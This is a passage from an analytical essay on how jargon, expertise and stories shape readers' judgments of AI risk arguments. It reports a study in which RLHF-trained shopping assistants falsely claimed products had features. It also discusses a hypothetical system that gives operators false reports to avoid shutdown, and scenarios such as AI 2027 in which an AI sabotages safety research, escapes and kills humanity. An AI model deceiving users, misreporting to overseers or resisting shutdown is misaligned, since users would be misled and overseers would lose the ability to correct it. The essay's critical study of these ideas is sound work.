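The lying model gets the same low score as the sincere one, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth. The model in the last row rejects only the statement it finds least probable, so its answers follow its beliefs, but it has a low threshold for saying "true". Leniency alone can therefore raise the index, as it can raise scores on the receptivity scale. The index would be undefined for a model that called everything true, because there would be no μ₀.

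Liang and colleagues used the index to study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 after training, with a 95 percent interval from 0.216 to 0.355. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that it had the feature 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 87.5 to 97.8 percent.

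The measure that researchers apply to people's judgments of syllogisms can be used on these percentages to separate leniency from discrimination. After training, the model was far more inclined to say yes. It was also worse at telling products with the feature from products without it, as its discrimination fell from about 2.3 standard deviations to 1.5. Yet evaluators gave its answers the top rating more than 80 percent of the time, well above the rate before training. The result comes from one training method on small models from 2023 and 2024, so other models may behave differently.

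The same researchers also counted specific kinds of misleading text. *Empty rhetoric*, fluent wording with no substance, is the closest to pseudo-profound bullshit, and it had no meaningful effect on how well shoppers chose. *Paltering*, misleading people with selected truths, did the most harm after training. An investment adviser palters if he mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. His statement is clear, so a reader who looks only for vague sentences would miss the deception.

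People also find it hard to agree on which text is misleading in these ways. Liang and colleagues had human judges label responses to check the language model that did the labelling in their main experiments. Agreement among the judges was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority of the judges 70 to 90 percent of the time.

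## Whether expertise protects readers

Most of the people who rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience or jargon knew little about the subject. Training might help, depending on what the training is in. Suppose an essay argues that AI will put many people out of work, and its author has added an irrelevant paragraph on how neural networks adjust their internal weights. Three readers could see through it in different ways:

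- A machine learning researcher is trained in the field the ornament comes from. She can tell that the paragraph has no bearing on employment.
- A labour economist is trained in the field of the argument. He knows what an account of job losses has to contain, so he can notice that something is missing even if he can't judge the paragraph.
- A logician is trained in reasoning generally. She can notice that the conclusion only repeats a premise, without knowing much about either subject.

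The researcher's training should stop her from rating the essay higher because of the ornament. The economist's and the logician's training should make them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, with or without ornament.

### Neuroscience students and neuroscience experts

According to Väth and colleagues, the 2008 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience tested 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts as well as the novices. The irrelevant neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to the students but not to the experts, and it lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

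One course may be too little training and a career enough, but the two groups were also tested differently. Each student rated explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each expert saw only one kind. Bennett and McLaughlin found that the effect is larger when the same people see both, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the design. Splitting the experts also left only about 24 in each condition, too few to rule out a modest rise in their ratings of circular explanations when neuroscience was added. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* raised the possibility that the groups also differed in personal factors unrelated to knowing neuroscience.

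The experts may have marked down good explanations because they took a pointless sentence about the frontal lobe as a sign of an incompetent author. If competent authors rarely write such sentences, this cue has a likelihood ratio below 1 and deserves some weight. But the explanations also gave the real cause, which the experts could judge directly, so they had little need of the cue. The original wording did say that the curse of knowledge happens *because* of a brain circuit, and an expert could fairly object to that claim. A machine learning researcher might similarly reject an essay on AI risk over a clumsy remark about neural networks that the argument doesn't need.

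These experts knew neuroscience, the source of the irrelevant details, but the findings to be explained came from psychology. Some study of psychology doesn't seem to be enough to protect readers, since *Psychology students are seduced by superfluous neuroscience* (Jarrett, 2015) describes students who were swayed by such details.

### Six levels of expertise

Väth and colleagues also ran an online experiment with people from a much wider range of backgrounds. Their 430 participants placed themselves on a six-level scale, from no high school diploma to a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field. Each person saw up to four of the 18 findings from 2008, each with a different combination of good or circular explanation and neuroscience or none. The neuroscience was now in a separate sentence, so it could no longer obscure whether the explanation gave a cause.

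The benefit of neuroscience shrank as expertise rose. The table, calculated from the study's fitted model, gives the factor by which neuroscience multiplied the odds that a rating fell above any given point on the scale, with 1 meaning no effect.

| Level | People | Effect of neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
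| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

In the model, the factor must shrink by the same proportion at every level, so the individual figures are approximate. For comparison, the odds of a higher rating were about twice as high for a good explanation as for a circular one.

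People with no more than a high school diploma gave neuroscience at least as much credit as they gave an actual cause, while neuroscientists rated explanations lower for including it. Knowledge of neuroscience may have protected them, but the result can't separate its effect from that of general education or training in psychology. The first four levels of the education scale differ in general education and not in neuroscience, and the "related fields" at the top may well include psychology. Eriksson's experiment has the same limitation. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave an irrelevant equation no detectable credit, but they differed from other readers in more than their mathematics.

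In an experiment by Väth and colleagues, expertise made people less lenient towards ornamented explanations but did not measurably improve their ability to tell good explanations from circular ones. The researchers had predicted an improvement, and they were struck that some people with years in academia gave circular explanations two or three points on a scale with a maximum of three.

An earlier study suggests that experts are better at telling good explanations from bad ones. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) asked 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences or in philosophy to judge explanations. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of 2.19 points. The gap was 1.23 points in the 2016 study of irrelevant detail from more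 basic sciences, which did not select people for expertise. If ratings follow a bell curve with the spread that Väth and colleagues give, an expert's rating of a good explanation would be higher than an expert's rating of a bad one about 81 percent of the time.

A small sample probably doesn't explain why Väth and colleagues saw no such advantage. Their 84 neuroscientists gave at most 336 ratings in total. If these varied about as much as the ratings in the 2019 study, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.2 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage but should have detected one of a full point. The results more likely differ because the two studies used different explanations and experts with different training. Graduate training also may not be what made the 2019 participants better at telling good explanations from bad ones, because people who already do this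 well may be more likely to go to graduate school.

The 2019 study also tested whether expertise reduces people's attraction to irrelevant reductive detail. Wilson and colleagues later failed three times to find that attraction in online participants, so it is unclear how much bias expertise could have reduced.

### Forgotten detail

Experts can overestimate how much they know about their own field. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. In the first experiment, which used generally familiar topics, people with more education judged their ability accurately. In the second, educated people overrated their ability to explain topics related to their college major. A third experiment traced the error to people's failure to recognise how much detail they had forgotten since learning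 it.

A college major is a modest kind of expertise, and people who work with the material every day have less chance to forget it. The finding best fits someone who studied a subject once and moved on, such as a machine learning researcher who took two economics courses fifteen years ago. She remembers understanding how competition between firms works. She may feel qualified to judge an essay's claim that competition will force companies to release unsafe systems, although she has forgotten the conditions under which it would hold. The experiments measured how well people thought they could explain things, so they are indirect evidence about how people judge someone else's argument.

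People seem more modest about fields they have never studied. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* compared experts and novices in history, medicine, physics and psychology. On average, experts rated their knowledge outside their own discipline at 8.3 percent and novices rated theirs at 9.2 percent, not a significant difference. But participants answered a direct question about other disciplines. The argument of an essay on AI risk can move from machine learning to economics without any signal, so a modest expert may not notice that she has left her field.

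### Order and wording in philosophers' judgments

Philosophers are a good test of whether general training in reasoning helps, since they evaluate arguments for a living. *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a sample of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test. But people who reflect more may be more likely to study philosophy, so the training may not be the cause.

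Philosophers' expertise doesn't seem to protect their judgments of particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their verdicts about as much as it influenced other people's. They studied the question again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects.

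Each participant rated how bad two actions were. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other case, someone saves the five by putting a person in the boxcar's path, either with a push (Push) or through a trapdoor (Drop). The table shows the percentage of participants who rated both actions equally bad.

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
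|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42 | 52 |

The order in which people see examples shouldn't affect whether they judge that killing one person to save five is always equally bad. The ethicists' judgments shifted most with the order, but the difference between them and other philosophers was not quite statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons.

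Wording mattered even more. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. Officials can save 200 for certain, or take a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many would die, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when the same options described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, 83 and 43 percent chose it.

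Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest and were swayed just as much. Participants who were familiar with the cases, or who said they had expertise on those problems, were no less swayed.

One objection is that the philosophers were not making a mistake. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "600 will die" could mean at least 600. If so, the two descriptions differ and the choices should too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second problem each person saw, but the choices there moved towards an even split. They add that people who knew the research on framing presumably understood that the numbers were meant to be exact.

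Philosophers call the claim that special training protects their intuitions the *expertise defence*, and some still support it in part. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that a more precise notion of philosophical expertise partly vindicates it. In another study, described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word usually invites but the context rules out, but they were no less prone to the bias that this skill seems most suited to prevent.

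Moral dilemmas differ from forecasts about AI, and changing the order of two cases is different from adding ornament to prose. Still, both essays on AI risk rely on examples and wording. "A 5 percent chance of disaster" and "a 95 percent chance that nothing goes wrong" can describe the same estimate, and these results give little reason to think that training in logic makes a reader immune to the difference in wording.

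### An argument with premises from several fields

An essay on AI risk may combine machine learning, economics, computer security and philosophy. Machine learning researchers are probably better protected than other readers. They can tell whether a technical passage bears on the argument, just as neuroscientists in the online experiment gave no credit for irrelevant neuroscience. They know which results others have reproduced, and they can check more factual claims from memory, so hearing a claim often may influence them less. They are also used to equations. Many of the disputed premises, such as whether training can give a system goals its makers did not intend, fall within their field.

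But Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, argues that experts often can't transfer their proficiency even to domains that seem similar. A researcher who notices when a sentence about neural networks adds nothing to an argument may miss the same flaw in a sentence about game theory.

The earlier example of five events that must all happen for people to lose control of AI shows how much this could matter. Suppose, generously, that a machine learning researcher knows the moderate author's estimates for the first three are right: an 80 percent chance that a company builds a system more capable than people, a 50 percent chance that the system has unintended goals, and a 50 percent chance that its makers fail to notice. She can say only that the last two events, the system getting past its restrictions and nobody regaining control, each have a probability between 30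 and 70 percent. Her range for all five happening is then about 2 to 10 percent. A reader who could give only the 30 to 70 percent range for every event would get 0.2 to 17 percent. The researcher's knowledge narrows the range a great deal, but her highest figure is still more than five times her lowest.

Specialists in the other fields may not be able to settle the rest. Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, notes that experts outperform novices in some domains, such as chess and meteorology, but generally not in others, such as long-term political forecasting. Predicting whether governments and companies could regain control of an escaped system is more like political forecasting than weather forecasting.

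The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for experts passing judgment outside their field. One of the examples in Ballantyne (2018) is the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has dismissed philosophy as useless. An eminent machine learning researcher who declares the whole case for AI risk sound or absurd might be trespassing on economics and security. Lay readers may trust her on those parts of the case as much as on machine learning, even though her expertise covers only machine learning.

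It is not always clear who is trespassing, though. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to another of Ballantyne's examples, the biologist Richard Dawkins, because he had made religion the main focus of his career for at least a decade. Why shouldn't that make him a scholar of religion? A machine learning researcher who has spent ten years on AI risk could make the same case for herself. In that time she can learn the economics and security she lacked, but she cannot build a record of correct forecasts about events that are still in the future.

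## Specialist vocabulary in writing about AI risk

People who have spent years on AI risk share a vocabulary that newcomers have to learn. These terms save space, since a writer can explain an argument once and then refer to it in two words. But a writer can also use a term where nobody has given an argument. To check, a reader can replace the term with a plain sentence and see whether that sentence still supports the conclusion.

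Suppose a journalist writes that a bank failed because of a "maturity mismatch". In plain words, the bank had made long-term loans with money that its depositors could withdraw the next day. That explains how the bank could fail. If the journalist blames "systemic fragility" instead, the plain version is that the bank belonged to a system that was likely to fail, which explains very little.

An argument can pass this test and still be unsound, because the plain sentence may be false. If it fails, the conclusion may still be true and the missing reasons may be in another text, but the reader knows which reasons to look for.

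### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in that statement and adds a stronger one that predictions of catastrophe need:

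- *Goal realization*: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. So an agent can find an aim useful without pursuing it at any cost.

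A simple case shows why some people expect agents to pursue power. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to three, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves a system's goal. The system will choose the door with three outcomes 75 percent of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. They defined a state's power as its average value across many possible goals, and showed that the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to high-power states. Developers don't choose their systems' goals at random, though, so the theorem doesn't settle what trained systems will do.

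"Instrumental convergence" stands for a real argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid destruction, because it can't fetch coffee if it is destroyed. The paper adds that penalising power-seeking during training could reward systems for seeking power discreetly. The passage would make the same argument without the term.

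Suppose an essayist writes that advanced AI will take over because of instrumental convergence. In plain words, AI will take over because power helps with almost any goal. This doesn't explain why the system would want power more than anything it would have to sacrifice, or why nobody could stop it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies two further premises the argument needs, namely that developers can't reliably remove a tendency to seek power before releasing a system, and that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity.

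Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, which is weaker than showing that the claim is false. Some of his evidence is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

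### Recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with codifying the term in 2001 and 2007. He used it to mean improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not only in its performance on tasks.

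This definition doesn't specify how fast the process goes. Suppose the first improved system takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. All the generations will then arrive within 60 months, however many there are. If each takes 110 percent as long instead, the tenth alone will take about 28 months. AI helps build better AI in both cases, but only the shrinking intervals could produce an explosion, and only if the gains from each generation don't shrink too.

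A writer who predicts an explosion therefore has to explain what the systems would improve and why the improvements would continue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes three mechanisms of improvement: better code and designs, better data, and groups of AI systems that specialise and divide the work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets the strict condition that, for improvements to continue, each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that is better at making further improvements.

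The term adds nothing to the argument when a writer infers an intelligence explosion just from the fact that AI writes much of a company's code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating research assistance as evidence of a sustained, highly autonomous process, and notes that improving one component need not improve a system's general research ability.

Readers also have to check what a writer means by "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Both companies could be right if OpenAI is counting partial automation. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), software developers now also use the term for programs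 that improve their own prompts and tools while the underlying model stays the same. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) applies it to the development of an AI character and explicitly makes no claim about an intelligence explosion.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes how this ambiguity affected a working group in October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The members soon realised that they had to decide whether "recursive self-improvement" still applied if humans performed some of the steps. Conitzer thinks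 the deeper problem was that they expected different outcomes, so a shared definition would have removed only part of the disagreement.

### Stochastic parrot

Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the term *stochastic parrot* in 2021 to describe large language models. They defined it as a model that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, 2023).

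The term supports an argument for checking what a chatbot tells you. In plain words, the system produces likely strings of words without comparing them with the world, so a confident answer may be false. That is a good reason to be careful, at least with a system that cannot look things up.

Calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" does not support the conclusion that AI can't be dangerous. In plain words, the argument is that AI can't be dangerous because it strings words together without reference to their meaning. But a biological virus understands nothing and can kill millions of people. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes what a system is from how capable it is. It adds that people who think of language models as parrots may underestimate them, which could make those people more vulnerable to the risks and weaken demand for regulation.

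A dismissive writer could supply the missing premise by claiming that a system which only recombines surface patterns will fail at unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can test this:

- *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) reports that models needed only one example defining the invented idiom "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity before they could interpret new uses of it.
- *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks resembling invented languages and presents the results as evidence that models form abstractions based on meaning. It also notes that people often apply the term to models that differ substantially from those Bender and colleagues discussed.

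These results weaken the claim that models can only repeat. They don't show that models understand language as people do, or that a model could escape human control.

### Hype

*Hype* is an ordinary word that no particular paper introduced. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) attributes its popularity in discussions of technology to the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", which tracks new technologies from inflated expectations to disillusionment. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about AI's performance or capabilities, or descriptions of AI systems, that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support.

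A critic who calls emotion-recognition software hype may be arguing that employers should not use it to choose staff, because nobody has shown that it detects emotions. Warnings can also contain unproven claims. The historian Lee Vinsel coined *criti-hype* for criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about a technology and helps to spread them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of the US senator Jeff Merkley, whose concern that emotion recognition could help governments spot dissidents with great accuracy presupposes that the software works.

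People also dismiss AI companies' warnings about catastrophe by saying "They're just hyping their products." Put plainly, their argument is that the companies profit if people think their systems are powerful, so the systems aren't dangerous. That conclusion doesn't follow, although the profit motive does make the warnings weaker evidence. Suppose companies would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who thought the danger was 10 percent likely should raise that to about 14 percent. A stronger motive to exaggerate would bring the ratio closer to 1.

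Conitzer doubts that a company would market its product by saying how much damage it can do. This is not a strong reply, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. He accepts that scepticism is natural when some of these companies may soon go public at very high valuations, but a profit motive can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell.

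### What experiments on wording have tested

Research on jargon suggests that such terms may lend credibility to a thin argument, as Cruz and Lombrozo found with circular explanations in science, or may make outsiders feel that a text is not for them. As with equations, both effects could occur at once. *Against jargon* (2017) argues that in any community, new terms can signal insider status and alienate everyone else, although a term for a central idea may help newcomers see that there is something to learn. These predictions apply less clearly to familiar words such as "hype" and "parrot" than to "instrumental convergence".

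The closest experiment is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested *anthropomorphic* language, or language that attributes human characteristics to AI. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two other groups read about recommendation systems, one in each style. The analysis covered 815 people, 718 of them in these four groups.

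Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including concern about losing control of AI and confidence in safety testing. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence for 12 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the evidence for the other was inconclusive.

The other 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society less positively, and the results were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had shifted than if they hadn't. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain some of that change. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. Content therefore seems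 to have mattered more than style, but both versions of the neutral articles used everyday English, so the experiment doesn't show how readers respond to technical terms.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied the name of a decision-making system. In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten names. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system" and less controllable than "computer program", but the name did not significantly change how well they expected the system to perform 13 tasks compared with a human.

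In the second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that assigned or evaluated work. Compared with a system called "artificial intelligence", they considered one called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer, and they trusted one called either of those or a "robot" more. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating work but the worst for assigning it. These terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so people may have been imagining different machines.

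Other research varies content along with vocabulary, or doesn't vary the wording at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts different readings on safety and found that the readings had similar, limited effects, but they differed in much more than their terms. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* asked Americans about "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" without defining them, and the median forecasts were two and five years. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* used the plainer terms "expert-level" and "superhuman", and found that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. The answers are close, but the surveys used different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

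None of these studies separates the effects of AI risk jargon from those of content, so both predictions are untested for such writing. Researchers could test them directly by giving people a thin or a full version of the argument that AI systems will seek power, with or without the term "instrumental convergence". They could measure how credible people found the argument, how concerned they were, and whether they felt the text was meant for them.

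### Disputes over the field's own terms

AI safety writers often criticise their own vocabulary. The *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, lists a post titled "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'". *Takeoff* is the transition to AI far more capable than people, and an outsider could easily find the word "slow" reassuring. A similar list on the Alignment Forum includes "Stop talking about p(doom)". The term *p(doom)* means the probability a person assigns to catastrophe.

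*3 suggestions about jargon in EA* objects to writers in the effective altruism movement using "existential risk" to mean only extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition also covers a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity can't recover. If someone puts extinction at 2 percent and permanent dystopia at 5 percent, and rules out irrecoverable collapse, her estimate of existential risk is 7 percent. A reader who doesn't know which meaning she intends could misread her estimate by a factor of more than three.

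*Dreams of AI alignment* makes a more serious accusation, attributing much of the case for AI accidents to "subtle word games". The post's author once trusted the field to keep undeserved connotations out of its work. The charge is too broad to assess as a whole, but a reader can check it one term at a time. For example, a writer's use of "instrumental convergence" is open to this charge if it moves from the claim that power is useful to the claim that an AI would pursue it with catastrophic results, without giving a reason.

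Outside critics make a related complaint about "alignment". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts the word's popular sense, moral harmony between AI and human values, with narrow technical stand-ins such as learning which answers people prefer. If a company announces that its new model is better aligned, but means that people rated its answers more highly, the announcement is no evidence that a much more capable successor would be safe. The double meaning can make such announcements sound more reassuring than they should. Some AI safety writers agree, and one post on the LessWrong list is titled "Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment (and we need the latter to survive)".

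The dispute over "deception" concerns evidence about what goes on inside a system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that deceiving someone requires giving false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and urges caution with the word where researchers can't establish both. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents, defends human-like vocabulary because it helps researchers predict behaviour. They can forecast the second half of an agent's behaviour much better if they infer its goal from the first half. The paper makes no claim about the mental states that the words would imply in a human.

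This defence may be enough for a forecast about what AI systems will do. The statement "The system gave its operators false reports whenever accurate ones would have led them to shut it down" supports a prediction that the system will do so again, whether or not it has anything like an intention. But the statement does not show that the system was hiding what it knew. A writer who claims this needs separate evidence, such as records showing that the system worked out the correct answer before giving the false one.

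## Polished AI risk essays and polished dismissals

A writer can carefully define every term and still win readers over with a story, a comparison or a memorable title. Four well-known texts are useful test cases. Two warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, and two reject that forecast.

### Three conditions

An essay *exploits* its readers' response to style if it meets three conditions:

1. The text has the stylistic feature, such as a vivid story.
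2. The feature makes this particular audience more confident of the conclusion.
3. The feature would do so whether or not the argument is sound.

The third condition separates stories and slogans from features such as a numbered list of premises, which makes readers more confident if the premises hold up and less confident if they don't. The conditions don't depend on the writer's intentions, so a sincere writer who tells stories well can meet all three. A propagandist fails the second if his writing bores readers.

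Anyone can check the first condition by reading the text, but the other two need experiments. Without an experiment, a reader can still restate the argument as plain premises, leave out the device, and ask whether any premise has less support. If no premise does, the device was decorative. If one has lost support, she can ask whether the device was evidence for that premise or a substitute for evidence.

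### Parables and a title

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They need roughly these premises:

1. Companies grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what a system is aiming at.
2. A superintelligence grown this way will almost certainly want something its makers did not intend.
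3. Whatever it wants, it can get more of it by taking resources that people need to live.
4. It will win any conflict with people.
5. Its makers can't learn from the first serious mistake, because that mistake kills them.

The book is full of parables. In one, bird-like aliens feel strongly that some numbers of stones in a nest are correct and others are wrong. The parable helps a reader imagine a mind that cares about something she finds pointless. But Yudkowsky and Soares invented the aliens, so the parable isn't evidence for the second premise. A longer story follows Sable, an invented AI that escapes from the company that made it and destroys humanity. The story bears on the fourth premise if every step in it is feasible, which a lay reader can't judge.

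The comparison with evolution provides stronger evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception and eat sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A process that selected for one thing produced minds that want another, which gives the second premise some support. How much is debatable, because this is a single case and developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system and change it before they release it.

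The title works as a slogan and states the conclusion as certain. If a reader accepts the first premise and gives each of the other four a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, she should give the conclusion about a 66 percent chance. To be 95 percent sure of it from this argument alone, she would have to be nearly 99 percent sure of each of those four.

### A story with dates

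*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Lifland retells the plot in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. An invented company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. By the end of the year OpenBrain's AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down, and its AI turns out to share its makers' goals.

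In plain premises, the more pessimistic ending needs the following:

1. AI will automate coding at the leading company within a few years.
2. Automated research will then produce superintelligence in about a year.
3. The resulting system will have goals its makers did not intend.
4. Rivalry will stop companies and governments from slowing down for long enough to fix this.
5. People will hand the system so much control that they can't take it back.

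Without the story, the first three premises would keep most of their support, because the website also has research supplements on timelines, takeoff speed and the goals an AI might acquire. The fourth depends most on the story, since the other two supplements cover computing power and security, and none is mainly about how executives and governments make decisions. A story can show that such decisions are possible, but not that they are likely. As further evidence, Lifland reports that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't rely on luck, and had trouble making one seem realistic. That difficulty may reflect the world, or it may reflect what these writers find realistic.

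Detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true, because every added event also has to happen. People often overlook the drop in likelihood. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Lifland acknowledges the trade-off and thinks the team gave the specific goals in the story only a 10 or 20 percent chance. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, although nearly everyone dies in the ending the team thought more likely.

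But he has a reasonable reply to anyone who would cut every unlikely event. If something bizarre has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, then in any single month, most likely nothing bizarre will happen. But over two years there is about a 52 percent chance of at least one such event, so a story in which every month is ordinary would also mislead.

The date in the title misled some readers too. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows something like their *mode*, the single most likely year, and that their *medians*, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 an 8 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 14 percent and 2029 9 percent, and spreads the rest over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029, and she sees a 72 percent chance that the event won't happen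 by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was "just one of many possible futures". Even so, Lifland says the name contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had expected.

### The argument over the timelines model

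The most detailed criticism concerns the first premise. The timelines supplement forecasts when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from the *time horizon*, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers put this at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed that it would take 4.5 months to double. They gave a 40 to 45 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

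In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who writes as titotal calculated that on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The table shows how many months each kind of growth needs to reach a horizon of ten working years, Lifland's median threshold for a superhuman coder. The figures are based on 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any help AI gives to research.

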